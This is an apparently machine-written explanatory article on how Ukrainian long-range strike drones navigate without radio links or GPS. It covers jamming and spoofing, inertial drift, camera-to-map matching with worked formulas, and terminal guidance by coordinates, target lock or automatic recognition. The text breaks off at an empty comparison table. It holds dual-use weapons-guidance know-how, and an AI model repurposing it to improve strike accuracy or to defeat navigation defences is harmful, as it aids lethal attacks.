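# Autonomous navigation and terminal guidance in Ukrainian long-range strike drones

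## Why can't an operator steer these drones all the way to the target?

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it strikes. It does roughly the same job as a cruise missile but is slower and far cheaper, and it usually has a small piston engine and a propeller. Russia began using these drones in quantity in late 2022, the first year of its full-scale invasion, launching Iranian-designed Shaheds at Ukrainian cities and power stations. Ukraine had few long-range missiles, so it built its own drones to hit back. By June 2026, large Ukrainian attacks inside Russia had become almost daily, according to Stezhensky in *Ukraine lifts veil on Raid drone regiment behind strikes deep inside Russia*, an article for the Ukrainian outlet NV.

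These drones mostly fly into Russia without an operator steering them. The Earth's curvature blocks direct radio links over long distances, Russia jams signals, and an American satellite network works only in some areas.

### Middle strike, deep strike and the aircraft

Middle strikes reach roughly 30 to 200 km behind the front. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, attributes this definition to the Ukrainians and puts the drones' manufacturing cost in the thousands of dollars. These drones usually target supply trucks, air-defence systems, radars and command posts, many of which move. Deep strikes reach hundreds of kilometres or more, usually into Russia, and are mostly aimed at fixed targets such as refineries, depots and factories.

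Terms such as "mid-strike" describe missions better than they describe aircraft. In *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (2026), the South China Morning Post published a photograph of soldiers preparing a "mid-strike" drone called the Zozulia, while Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, lists the same type with a range of 1,600 km.

The AN-196 Liutyi deep-strike drone is about the size of a car. The Washington Post's *These drones are hitting Russia's energy sector* (2025) put its explosive load at 165 pounds (75 kg). A newer version, the Liutyi RS, can fly up to 2,500 km, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Updated AN-196 RS and FP-6 Long-Range Drones* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2026 that this version had struck a refinery at Ukhta, 1,700 km from the border.

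The FP-1 is built partly out of plywood by Fire Point, a private Ukrainian company. Published figures for its warhead differ. Militarnyi's *Fire Point Develops FP-1 Drone for Intercepting Aerial Targets* gives a warhead of up to 113 kg and a range of up to 1,600 km. In Militarnyi's *CRPA Antennas and Cameras*, Fire Point's chief designer, Denys Shtilerman, puts the warhead at 50 to 60 kg and says an increase to 105 kg is on the way. The figures probably describe different versions or fuel loads, since a heavier warhead leaves less weight for everything else. The related FP-2 trades range for a heavier warhead. Shtilerman aimed for 158 kg at up to 200 km, which makes it a middle-strike weapon. The FP-6, an FP-1 with a new wing that doubles as a fuel tank, has a range of up to 3,400 km, according to Militarnyi.

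An FP-1 costs about $55,000, according to UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet citing the trade publication Defense Express. According to NV's *Fire Point makes ‘hundreds’ of drones daily, company says*, Fire Point's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, told the Guardian in July 2026 that the company makes "hundreds" of FP-1s and FP-2s a day. The ranges are better supported than this self-reported output figure because they can be checked against actual strikes. Photographs show the refinery at Omsk, more than 2,500 km away, on fire after an attack on 8 October 2026, and an earlier *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reported a hit in November at almost 3,000 km.

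### From planning to impact

A deep strike begins with planning, which can take weeks. Stezhensky says this involves collecting information on the target, countering the air defences and opening a corridor through them, all before a drone takes off. The military does this planning rather than the manufacturer, Terekh told TWZ, an American defence news site. Terekh was answering a question about Fire Point's Flamingo cruise missile, but added that the process is almost the same for a drone. During planning, people decide nearly everything about the strike, including the target, its exact location, the route and the timing.

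A person can still hold a drone back at launch, but little else seems left to decide. Michigan Public's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026), an NPR report from a field in eastern Ukraine, describes a soldier checking the flight plans on a laptop. The team launched at least ten aircraft in about two hours, then drove away because Russian forces hunt launch crews. The Liutyi takes off on landing gear and needs a level surface, while the FP-1 uses a rocket booster to launch from a road, an open field or a riverbank. Stezhensky found with the Raid 413th Regiment that, for secrecy, most of a crew may not know where the drones are going, so those crew members could not notice a wrong destination.

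Transit comes next and lasts hours. The drone follows its stored plan, which an operator can change only over a working link. The approach is the last stretch before the target, where defenders tend to concentrate guns, missiles and jammers. An operator with a live picture could correct the drone's position, redirect it to another target or call off the attack.

The terminal phase is the final run to the target, often a dive, and takes a minute or less. The two kinds of mission differ most in this phase. In a middle strike with live video, the operator can choose one truck out of a convoy, follow it as it turns, and pull away if it turns out to be a bus. In a deep strike without a link, the drone flies to stored coordinates or to whatever its software has picked out in the camera image, and a person may have last assessed that target many hours earlier.

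### Why the radio link gives out

Ordinary control and video links use frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, and the Earth curves away beneath them. Engineers estimate the distance to this radio horizon with a simple rule:

d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the greatest distance in kilometres over smooth ground, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a ground antenna on a 10 m mast, a drone at 100 m drops out of view after about 54 km, and a drone at 1,000 m after about 143 km. To stay in view at 600 km, the drone would have to fly at about 20 km, roughly twice the cruising height of an airliner. Hills and buildings shorten all these distances, as does flying low, which helps a drone hide from radar.

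The signal's power also falls with the square of the distance, so at ten times the distance it is a hundred times weaker. A jammer, which is a transmitter that drowns out the link with noise, therefore has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the operator is. If the operator is 100 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 10 km from it, the noise reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the commands. Good link design, such as hopping between frequencies, offsets some of this disadvantage. A second aircraft can also relay the signal over the horizon. But a relay has to stay aloft, in view and free of jamming, and a flight of 1,000 km would need several of them, most over Russian territory.

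A satellite can relay signals beyond the horizon because it has a line of sight to both ends of the link. SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, holds a connection over longer distances than conventional radio and is less vulnerable to ordinary jamming, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times (2026). Ukraine's middle strikes rely heavily on Starlink and Starshield, a more secure version that SpaceX provides under government contracts.

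On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began to lose their connection above a certain speed, which gave some evidence of how heavily the drones relied on them. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) put the cut-off at anywhere between 72 and 161 km/h at first, and at 160 km/h a day later. Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026) reports that Oko Gora, a project that counts strikes from open sources, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than its average for the previous month. The drop is large, but one day is a small sample, and trouble with the links may also have reduced the footage on which such counts depend. By contrast, Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries resumed on 15 October, one day into the restrictions, after a pause of several days, according to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026).

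### What reaches a drone over Russia

The refinery strikes could continue because the drones did not use Starlink. NV's *Starlink restrictions won't affect Ukraine's ability to strike targets in Russia* (2026) cites an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that SpaceX limits Ukraine's use of both services to Ukrainian territory. That territory includes the parts Russia occupies, so an operator may have a satellite link over an occupied southern highway but not a short way across the Russian border. Kirill Lyukov, who runs drone technology at the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi the same thing about Russian territory.

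In July 2026, Zelensky asked President Donald Trump to help persuade Musk to permit Starlink on drones up to 200 km inside Russia, for attacks on ballistic missile launchers. People present told the Financial Times that Trump was non-committal and that they expected Musk to refuse. Permission would have extended only to that 200 km limit, and Omsk is more than 2,000 km beyond it.

Yevhen Karas, the commander of the Raid regiment, said that the regiment cannot direct its drones to targets at great depth because it has no technical means of keeping in contact with them, so it programs their flight paths beforehand. The French newspaper Le Monde published his remarks, and the Russian state outlet Vesti repeated them in *ВСУ столкнулись с трудностями с запуском дронов вглубь России из-за Starlink* (Balakirev, 2026), a report on Ukraine's trouble launching drones deep into Russia. Vesti has its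 own reasons to publicise a Ukrainian difficulty, but on this point its report matches what Ukrainian and American sources say.

Some deep-strike drones may have an intermittent link for part of the flight, but it is safest to assume that planners cannot count on one at the target. The Institute for the Study of War wrote that Ukrainian forces use "alternative communications systems" inside Russia, without naming them. Mobile phone networks are an obvious candidate. UNITED24 Media reported that Russia fitted its own drones with 4G modems and Ukrainian SIM cards before it turned to Starlink terminals. Whether Ukrainian deep-strike drones use Russian networks in the same way is not publicly settled. Such a link would be unreliable because phone masts direct their signal towards the ground and the Russian authorities can switch a network off.

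A drone with a satellite link may still be vulnerable to jamming where the service works. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports that Russia has deployed a jammer called Volna Kupol Garant that can destabilise Starlink over about 20 square kilometres, a figure that comes from Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's Defence Ministry. A circle of that area has a radius of about 2.5 km, enough to cover a depot or a bridge but far too small for a supply route. A drone at 150 km/h would cross it in about two minutes, but those would be the last two minutes before impact, when live video is most useful. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 28, 2026* (2026) argues that Moscow presents the system as a breakthrough to discourage Washington from giving Ukraine access.

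### Satellite navigation, jammed and spoofed

Losing the operator would matter less if the drone always knew where it was, but most drones rely on satellite navigation, a separate radio signal that can also be jammed. RSIS says that guidance software which needs no link makes a drone immune to jamming, but this is true only for jamming of the link, not of satellite navigation.

The American GPS, Russian GLONASS and European Galileo all work the same way. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver multiplies the difference between the sending and arrival times by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite, and distances to further satellites narrow this to a point. But the receiver's cheap clock is inaccurate, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by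 300 m. The receiver therefore has to solve for its clock error as well as its three coordinates, which takes at least four satellites. With a clear view of the sky, it can then calculate its position to within a few metres, and the error does not grow during the flight.

GPS is vulnerable because its signals are weak. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals reach the ground at around a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. By the same square law as before, the signal from a one-watt transmitter in plain view 10 km away is more than ten thousand times stronger. Jamming, the crudest way to exploit this, fills the band with noise until the receiver can no longer pick out the satellites. The receiver then reports that it has no fix, and the flight software can switch to other methods, starting from the last reliable position.

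A spoofer sends imitation satellite signals with altered timing, which cause the drone's receiver to compute a false position. Suppose a drone is flying north along its route and the false position is 5 km east of the true one. The autopilot steers left until the reported position is back on the route. The drone is then flying 5 km west of its route, while every reading looks normal.

Jamming and spoofing therefore call for different protection. A jammed drone needs another way to navigate, but a spoofed drone must first detect that its satellite position is false. It can do this by comparing that position with an independent estimate. A position that jumps 30 km in a second is clearly wrong, but one that drifts by a metre every second is much harder to tell from the effect of wind. Spoofing can also have worse results, because a jammed drone strays by an amount that depends on its own sensors,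 while a spoofed one can end up wherever the false signal happens to push it. This difference is relevant to the Ukrainian drones that have strayed into NATO countries.

Part of Fire Point's answer to jamming is the controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA), which Shtilerman says its drones carry. A CRPA is a group of small antennas set side by side, so a signal from any given direction reaches each one at a slightly different moment. Electronics adjust the timing and strength of each antenna's feed before adding them together, so that noise from the jammer's direction cancels out while signals from elsewhere remain. The same method can help against a ground-based spoofer, which also transmits from a single direction.

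Because a jammer's signal weakens with the square of distance, an antenna that cuts its noise a thousandfold means the jammer must be about thirty times closer to have the same effect. An antenna array can cancel noise from at most one fewer direction than it has elements, so enough transmitters spread around a site will overwhelm it. The array also loses the signals of satellites that lie in the directions it cancels.

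The claim that Fire Point's drones carry these antennas comes from the designer, and Militarnyi cites no outside test of how well they work over Russia. The company appears to still be improving its navigation. Terekh told TWZ that after each Flamingo mission the company studies how the missile reacted to electronic warfare, and UNITED24 Media reports that the company can fly and deliberately destroy several FP-1s a day in tests, partly to refine their navigation.

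### Flying on without a fix

When satellite navigation fails, a drone can still estimate its position from its own motion. Inertial navigation does this with accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The software adds up acceleration over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance. No outside signal takes part, so nobody can jam it. But it also adds up every error. A constant error of size b in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of

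½ × b × t²

after a time t, at least for the first ten minutes or so (on longer flights the curvature of the Earth changes the sum). With b at 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the estimate is 18 m off after one minute and 1.8 km off after ten. Errors in the gyroscopes are often worse. If the drone tilts by one degree more than its software has worked out, the accelerometers pick up 0.17 m/s² of gravity as if it were forward motion, and a single minute of that comes to about 300 m. Airliners and submarines carry sensors good enough to keep such errors small for hours. Sensors of that class can cost more than an entire FP-1.

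Cheap aircraft can fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates their current position from heading, airspeed, elapsed time and an allowance for wind. The errors grow in proportion to distance and time rather than to the square of time, but they still become large. The table shows two of these errors for an assumed speed of 150 km/h. The figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements of any Ukrainian drone.

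| Flight since the last good fix | Heading wrong by 1 degree | Wind estimate wrong by 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (25 km) | 0.4 km | 1.2 km |
| 1 hour (150 km) | 2.6 km | 7.2 km |
| 4 hours (600 km) | about 10 km | about 29 km |
| 16 hours 40 minutes (2,500 km) | about 44 km | 120 km |

The heading column is the distance multiplied by the sine of one degree, 0.0175. The wind column is 2 m/s multiplied by the number of seconds in the air. That is a light breeze, and a wind forecast for a place a thousand kilometres behind enemy lines can easily be off by that much. Real wind errors may be smaller than those in the table, because winds shift along the way and an error in one hour may cancel part of an error in another.

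The time since the last fix (first column) matters more than the length of the whole journey, because one good fix from any source removes nearly all the accumulated drift. A drone that loses satellite signals over the border but recovers them an hour later loses little accuracy. If it loses them for only the last ten minutes, it arrives about a kilometre off, which can put it in the wrong part of a refinery or outside the fence. Jammers tend to be near the sites they protect, so satellite fixes are most likely to fail close to the target, where the drone most needs an accurate position.

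A drone that its operator can't contact still has to navigate and find its target. To navigate, it needs to update its position without radio signals, which it can do if it can match camera images of the ground to a map. But even perfect navigation only brings it to the coordinates entered before launch. Those may be off by a few metres, which can be enough for a 50 to 100 kg warhead to leave a crater beside a distillation column instead of wrecking it. If the coordinates were exact, a target such as an aircraft or launcher may still have moved since they were recorded.

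## How does a drone find its position by looking at the ground?

A drone that has lost its satellite fix can photograph the ground and match the image to a stored map. A good match gives its position to within metres or tens of metres and corrects the drift that has built up since the last fix. The idea is older than GPS. American cruise missiles relied on it in the 1980s, and Ukrainian drones use a much cheaper version.

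### The cruise-missile ancestors

The US Navy's Tomahawk missile carried two matching systems, one for heights and one for pictures.

Terrain contour matching (TERCOM) locates a missile by the height of the ground it flies over. A radar altimeter measures the missile's distance to the ground, and an air-pressure sensor gives its height above sea level. Subtracting the first from the second gives the height of the ground. The missile repeats this as it flies straight ahead, producing a profile of the hills and valleys it has crossed. Its computer then searches a stored grid of heights for the track that best fits the profile.

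Suppose the measured heights are 120, 135, 150 and 140 m. One track on the map has heights of 121, 133, 152 and 139 m, an average difference of 1.5 m. Another has 120, 120, 125 and 150 m, an average difference of 12.5 m, so the computer picks the first track. Real profiles are much longer, but the method still needs some relief, because over a plain every track has nearly the same profile.

The Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC) compared a photograph of the ground near the target with a stored scene. The computer reduced the photograph to a grid of light and dark cells, slid the grid over the stored scene, and counted how many cells matched at each position. The position with the most matches gave a fix accurate to roughly ten metres. TERCOM first had to bring the missile close enough for the camera to photograph the area shown in the stored scene.

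Specialists had to prepare each DSMAC scene in advance, so a missile carried only a few. Cheap storage has removed that limit. At one pixel per square metre, an image of a strip of ground 1,000 km long and 20 km wide has 20 billion pixels. In black and white it takes up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A modern drone can therefore look for a match anywhere along its route.

### From a photograph to a position

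The stored map is usually a satellite image in which every pixel has known coordinates, and public imagery is good enough. *NGPS* (Sharma, 2026), a robotics paper on flying without GPS, used Google Earth images in which each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground. Russia also appears to use Google imagery to navigate the Geran, its version of the Shahed, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026).

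The live photograph won't line up with the map straight away. At twice the height, the camera covers twice the width of ground, so the software rescales the picture using the measured height and turns it to match the drone's heading. It also has to correct for tilt. If the camera points away from straight down by an angle θ that the software has not allowed for, the centre of the picture is off by

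h × tan θ

where h is the height above the ground. One degree shifts the result by 1.7 m at a height of 100 m and by 17 m at 1,000 m. A drone banking by five degrees at 1,000 m would be 87 m out if its software assumed that it was level.

The software then searches the map for the best match. The search area grows with the distance the drone may have drifted since its last fix. If the drone's wind estimate is wrong by 2 m/s, the area is a circle of about 4.5 square kilometres after ten minutes without a fix, and 163 square kilometres after an hour. Frequent fixes keep the area small, but the software still has to centre it in the right place. At 4 m/s, Sharma's software found a match 64% of the time when it searched around the drone's last known position, and 85% of the time when it used the drone's speed to predict its next position.

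Finally, a filter combines the match with the position that the drone has estimated from its own motion. In the simplest case, with one direction and one match, the filter moves the estimated position towards the match by a fraction

K = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ is the uncertainty of the motion estimate and σ₂ is the uncertainty of the match. If the motion estimate is good to 100 m and the match to 10 m, K is 0.99 and the drone adopts the match almost entirely. If the match is also good only to 100 m, K is 0.5 and the drone goes halfway.

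Much depends on getting σ₂ right. Sharma's software estimates it from how well the two pictures agree, so that a poor match has little influence. Compared with trusting every match equally, this cut the typical error from 3.3 m to 2.9 m. (Typical error here means the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses.)

### How software scores a match

The obvious way to compare two pictures is to subtract the brightness of each pixel in one from the same pixel in the other. This works badly because the satellite took its picture on another day in different light. Normalised cross-correlation (NCC) gets around the problem by comparing patterns of light and dark:

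NCC = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightnesses of matching pixels in the live image and the map, and ā and b̄ are the average brightnesses of each patch. The result ranges from 1 for the same pattern to −1 for a pattern with light and dark reversed, and 0 means no relation. The table compares a four-pixel live image with three places on a map.

| Patch | Brightness of the four pixels | Average difference from the live image | NCC |
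|---|---|---|---|
| Live image | 20, 40, 60, 80 | – | – |
| Map, place A | 110, 120, 130, 140 | 75 | 1.0 |
| Map, place B | 40, 20, 80, 60 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Map, place C | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 40 | −1.0 |

For place A, the live pixels differ from their average by −30, −10, 10 and 30, and the map pixels differ from theirs by −15, −5, 5 and 15. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the results gives 1,000. The squares of the two sets add up to 2,000 and 500, and the square root of their product is also 1,000, so the NCC is 1,000 / 1,000 = 1. Place A has the same pattern as the live image, but in brighter light and with less contrast, and simple subtraction would have picked place B instead.

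NCC can still fail if something that was lighter than its surroundings on the map is now darker than them. Snow can cause this reversal by turning dark fields white around a cleared road, so the right place may score like place C.

Learned features are an attempt to get past this. A neural network picks out distinctive points in an image, such as the corner of a road, and describes the surroundings of each as a long list of numbers. Its training pushes it to produce similar lists for the same place seen in different light, in another season or from another angle. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization*, compare two lists f and g with

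s = (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖)

which is the NCC calculation without the subtraction of averages, and with learned numbers in place of pixel brightnesses. The software then checks the geometry. One shift, rotation and change of scale should account for most of the matched points, and it throws out the points that don't fit.

Other methods ignore appearance almost completely. *SWA-PF* (Yuan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to label each part of the live image and of the map by surface type, such as roof, road or vegetation. The software scatters thousands of guesses about the drone's position over the map, scores each by how well the labels agree, and concentrates the next round of guesses around the best ones. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) matches only the shapes and arrangement of buildings against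 a public database of building outlines.

Neural networks don't always beat older matching methods such as NCC. On one flight at 200 m, Yuan and colleagues measured a typical error of 6.6 m for their own method and 22 m for a method that scored matches with NCC. Three published neural-network methods did worse than both, with errors between 66 and 359 m. Those three treated each frame separately, whereas Yuan and colleagues' method combines evidence from many frames. Networks also tend to do worse in places unlike the ones they trained on, which matters for a drone whose makers can't make practice flights over its target area.

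### Measuring movement is not the same as finding a position

Cameras can also help a drone that has no map. Visual odometry compares each photograph with the one before it. If a crossroads moves 50 pixels down the picture in one second, and each pixel covers 0.8 m of ground, the drone has flown 40 m. This measures movement over the ground, so it includes the effect of the wind, which a drone using dead reckoning has to estimate.

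But odometry accumulates errors, as inertial navigation does. With a single camera, the calculated distance also depends on the drone's estimated height. If that estimate is 5% too high, every distance will be 5% too long, an error of 30 km on a 600 km flight.

In Sharma's tests, odometry alone had a typical error of 10.4 m over five flights, compared with 2.9 m when the software also matched photographs to the map. The gap was widest over farmland, where the errors were 15.3 m and 2.7 m. The farmland flight covered only about 1.5 km, so odometry was off by about 1% of the distance. At the same rate, a drone would be 6 km off after 600 km. That is much less than the 29 km caused by a small error in the wind estimate, but still too far off to hit a refinery.

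Matching the ground to a map corrects the drift from odometry, because the match's accuracy doesn't depend on how far the drone has flown. Most systems use both methods. In Sharma's system, map matching gives a position once or twice a second, and odometry fills in between matches or when no match is good enough. Mitchell reports in *NAVAI Navigation Validated for GNSS-Denied UAS Operations* that UAVOS and Mira Aerospace, two makers of uncrewed aircraft, tested a similar combination at 16,000 m.

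### How accurate is it in published tests?

The four papers used different methods, maps and measures of error, so the last column of this table is not a ranking.

| Study | Flights | Map | Computer | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 5 flights of 6 to 12 minutes at 60–150 m; city, suburb, farmland | Satellite image | Small computer on the drone | 2.9 m overall; 6.0 m at 150 m |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 routes in Hangzhou, China, at 150–500 m | Satellite image of up to 2 × 2 km | Desktop with graphics card | Under 10 m |
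| Zhang and colleagues | 20 flights of about 4 to 11 km in Qingdao and Changsha, China; city, countryside, forested hills | Satellite image | Powerful workstation | About 18 m on average |
| Terlizzi and Fathian | 7 flights of 0.4 to 3.2 km around Denver, USA, at about 100 m | Building outlines over 113–452 km² | Desktop-class graphics card | 4 to 41 m when it found the place |

Some of these averages make the systems look more accurate than they were, because they exclude failures. Zhang and colleagues treated any error above 50 m as "drift" and left those stretches out of both their average and their success rate. Terlizzi and Fathian reported errors only for successful flights. Their software located all seven flights when it had to search 254 square kilometres, but only five when it had to search 452. It still did better than the two older methods they tested, neither of which located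 any of the flights at 254 square kilometres.

None of the tests closely resembled a flight to a Russian refinery. The longest was 11 km, which an attack drone flying at 150 km/h covers in under five minutes. Sharma's drone flew at 2 to 4 m/s, less than a tenth of that speed, with its camera on a stabilised mount. That system was the only one of the four that ran on a computer small enough for the drone to carry. The flights around Denver took place near midday, and six of the seven were in fair weather without snow.

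Attack drones also change height often to avoid air defences, which makes matching harder. On the one route where Yuan and colleagues varied the height, between 150 and 500 m, the older methods failed almost completely while their own kept working. Sharma's error roughly tripled when the height rose from 100 to 150 m, because each pixel covered more ground. Yuan and colleagues got good results at several times that height with a different camera and method, so greater height alone does not prevent matching.

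Short tests are still informative about the accuracy of a single fix, because map matching doesn't accumulate error, but they are much less informative about long gaps between fixes. Suppose a drone crosses 200 km of forest without a match. At 150 km/h this takes 80 minutes, and a wind estimate wrong by 2 m/s puts the drone 9.6 km off. It then has to search about 290 square kilometres to find its position again. Terlizzi and Fathian's software always succeeded in a smaller search area than this but sometimes failed in a larger one, even with a city full of buildings to match.

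### When the match fails

Cloud is the simplest cause of failure, because an ordinary camera can't photograph the ground through it. Central Russia is overcast for much of the winter. The drone can descend below the cloud, where each photograph covers less ground and guns can reach it more easily, or stay above and let the error in its estimated position grow.

A drone with an infrared camera can still see the ground at night, but the camera records heat, so a road that is still warm after sunset may look quite different from the same road in a daytime satellite image. Street lighting can help the drone. An adviser to Ukraine's president warned that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones might force the country to turn off lights, starting with roads and highways (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*).

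Open water has nothing for the software to match. Waves move and the surface is otherwise uniform, so the differences from the average in the NCC formula are mostly noise. Unbroken forest and large fields are nearly as bad. Sharma's software found a match in 84% of attempts over farmland and 92% over city rooftops. Yuan and colleagues' method worked poorly wherever vegetation or buildings filled most of the picture, because a view of only trees or only roofs contains little information about location.

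Sometimes the ground has features, but they have changed since the satellite image was taken. Farmers plough and harvest, builders put up warehouses, and fires, some started by earlier drones, destroy fuel tanks. Methods that match surface types or building outlines cope better with changes in colour and season, but outline matching still fails where the map is missing buildings. Snow can also cause these methods to fail. On one of the Denver flights, several days after snowfall, the software mistook patches of snow for buildings. It had found the correct position, but lost it as the false buildings accumulated, then recovered later in the flight.

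In all of these cases the software may report that it has no good match. A confident match to the wrong place is more dangerous, because the drone then steers by it. Housing estates built to a standard plan, grids of fields and rows of identical storage tanks all contain places that look alike, and a larger search area contains more of them. Suppose the software tests a position every 10 m and a wrong place has a one-in-a-million chance of looking right. A search of 4.5 square kilometres covers 45,000 positions and produces a false match about once in 22 searches. A search of 254 square kilometres covers 2.5 million positions and should produce two or three false matches on average. Terlizzi and Fathian saw this effect when they made their method use only the arrangement of buildings and not their individual shapes. Successes fell from five flights out of seven at a search radius of 1 km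 to three out of seven at 9 km.

The main safeguard against false matches is the drone's own motion estimate. If the estimated error is within 200 m, the software can reject a match 5 km away. After a long gap between matches, however, the drone may be 5 km from its estimated position, so the check is weakest when there are the most look-alikes. Accepting a false match can also cause further errors, because the software starts its next search around the wrong place and the true position may lie outside the search area. Sharma acknowledges that a limited search area makes it harder to recover from a large jump in position. Requiring several matches in a row to agree helps, but takes longer.

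Drones that share a map, a method and a route may also make the same errors, in which case sending more of them would not average the errors out. When Yuan and colleagues ran their software five times on the same route, the large errors appeared in the same stretches each time, partly because the satellite had photographed the buildings from an angle.

### What Ukrainian drones are known to carry

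The best-documented system comes from Vermeer, a New York company. By summer 2025, its technicians were helping soldiers fit its camera module to drones in several units that attack strategic targets in Russia, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The module matches camera images to a stored three-dimensional map and works at up to 350 km/h, faster than most deep-strike drones fly. DroneXL's *Vermeer Bets American Strike Drones Are Useless Without a GPS Replacement* adds that the module navigates inertially between matches. For flights above cloud or over water, Vermeer also sells a system that takes its position from the stars.

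The evidence that the module works in combat comes from people with an interest in its success. Streem and a Vermeer employee told the Times that it had guided drones to verified hits, but the company doesn't discuss particular strikes. DroneXL points out that the companies vouching for the technology are customers rather than independent evaluators. It is also unclear how many drones carry the module. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Use Vermeer Optical Navigation System* reports that Streem told a defence forum in 2025 that the system was on "40-50 drones", which could mean individual aircraft or models.

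Price may limit how widely it spreads. Streem puts the cost at about $20,000 per aircraft, more than a third of the price of an FP-1. Fire Point seems to have chosen a cheaper approach. DroneXL reports that the company went through seven generations of GPS-free navigation in about three years and that the latest uses an inexpensive night camera to match terrain.

Artemis is a deep-strike drone similar to a Shahed, with a range of up to 1,600 km and a warhead of up to 40 kg. The defence software company Auterion (2025) developed it with an unnamed Ukrainian manufacturer for the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Auterion says that government evaluators approved the drone after flight tests in Ukraine that included navigation without GPS and a long transit. Official approval is stronger evidence than a founder's claim, although the report of it comes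 from Auterion. The company's announcement gives no position error and does not say how far the drone flew without GPS.

On middle-strike drones, terrain matching is a backup. In *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves*, Axe (2026) reports that the best medium-range drones of Ukraine's special operations forces switch to their own navigation when weather, terrain or jamming cuts the link to the operator. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that artificial intelligence lets its middle-strike drones navigate without reliable GPS.

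Russia has adopted the same method, which suggests that it works well enough to be worth copying. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser, said in October 2026 that both drones now had terrain matching.

It is hard to tell how much visual navigation contributes to Ukraine's long-range strikes, because photographs of the damage don't show how the drones reached their targets. Drones that hit targets more than 1,500 km inside Russia could have navigated by camera, or they could have lost GPS near the border, recovered it over areas with less jamming and relied on jam-resistant antennas near the target.

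### Can anyone spoof a camera?

According to the Times, Vermeer says nobody can jam or spoof its system because it neither sends nor receives a signal. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, went further in its summary of the article and called such a drone invulnerable to electronic warfare. Vermeer's narrower claim is correct, because a false satellite signal does not affect a photograph of the ground or the map stored in the drone.

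Spoofing can still mislead a drone that navigates by camera if it also has a satellite receiver, as Fire Point's drones do. If the navigation filter accepts both sources, a slow drift in the false satellite position can pull its estimate away from the true position. Spoofing can also shift the estimate before the camera takes over. If the estimate is already 5 km too far east, and the software searches only the surrounding 2 km of map, the true position is outside the search area and even the best match will be wrong.

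Cloud and smoke can block the light a camera needs, with the same effect as jamming a receiver. Look-alike terrain can mislead a drone much as spoofing does, but a spoofer can keep pushing the drone in the same direction for as long as its signal reaches it, while a false match can only misplace the drone within the area that the software searched. The resulting error may be a few hundred metres after a recent fix, or several kilometres after an hour of drift.

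Against spoofing, the camera is most useful as an independent position estimate that can expose a false satellite position. If the two estimates differ by 500 m, a series of clear matches between the camera images and the map is a good reason to ignore the satellite receiver. Visual matches are less reliable over snow-covered forest, so the software may have to choose between two positions that could both be wrong.

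## How does a drone recognise its target and steer into it?

Some drones dive on stored coordinates without checking what is there. Others use software to find or follow an object in the camera image during terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of the flight. Journalists and manufacturers tend to call all of them "AI drones". The label does not show whether a person chose the exact tower to hit or only the type of vehicle.

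### Coordinates, target lock and automatic target recognition

When a drone flies to coordinates, planners choose the target point in advance, such as the centre of a fuel tank. The software steers the drone until its estimated position reaches that point, regardless of what is there, so the drone would hit a fire engine parked in that spot.

The planners' choice is exact, but the drone's arrival isn't. Independent errors combine roughly as

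total error = √(a² + b² + c²)

where a is the error in the stored coordinates, b the navigation error and c the steering error. With 5 m in the coordinates, 10 m in navigation and 5 m in steering, the total is about 12 m. Getting rid of both 5 m errors would still leave 10 m. A drone that steers by the target's place in the camera image avoids the coordinate and navigation errors, because it no longer needs to know where the target or the drone itself is on a map.

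In target lock, a person marks a specific object, such as a truck, in the live image, and software follows it from frame to frame until impact. The drone needs a link only until the person marks the target. This suits front-line drones, which often lose their link in the last stretch. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) describes Ukrainian pilots increasingly relying on such software. A deep-strike drone usually has no link over the target, so nobody can mark it.

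In automatic target recognition, people specify a type of object and an area to search, and the software picks the individual object. The drone may therefore hit a vehicle that no person has looked at.

| | Coordinates | Target lock | Automatic target recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
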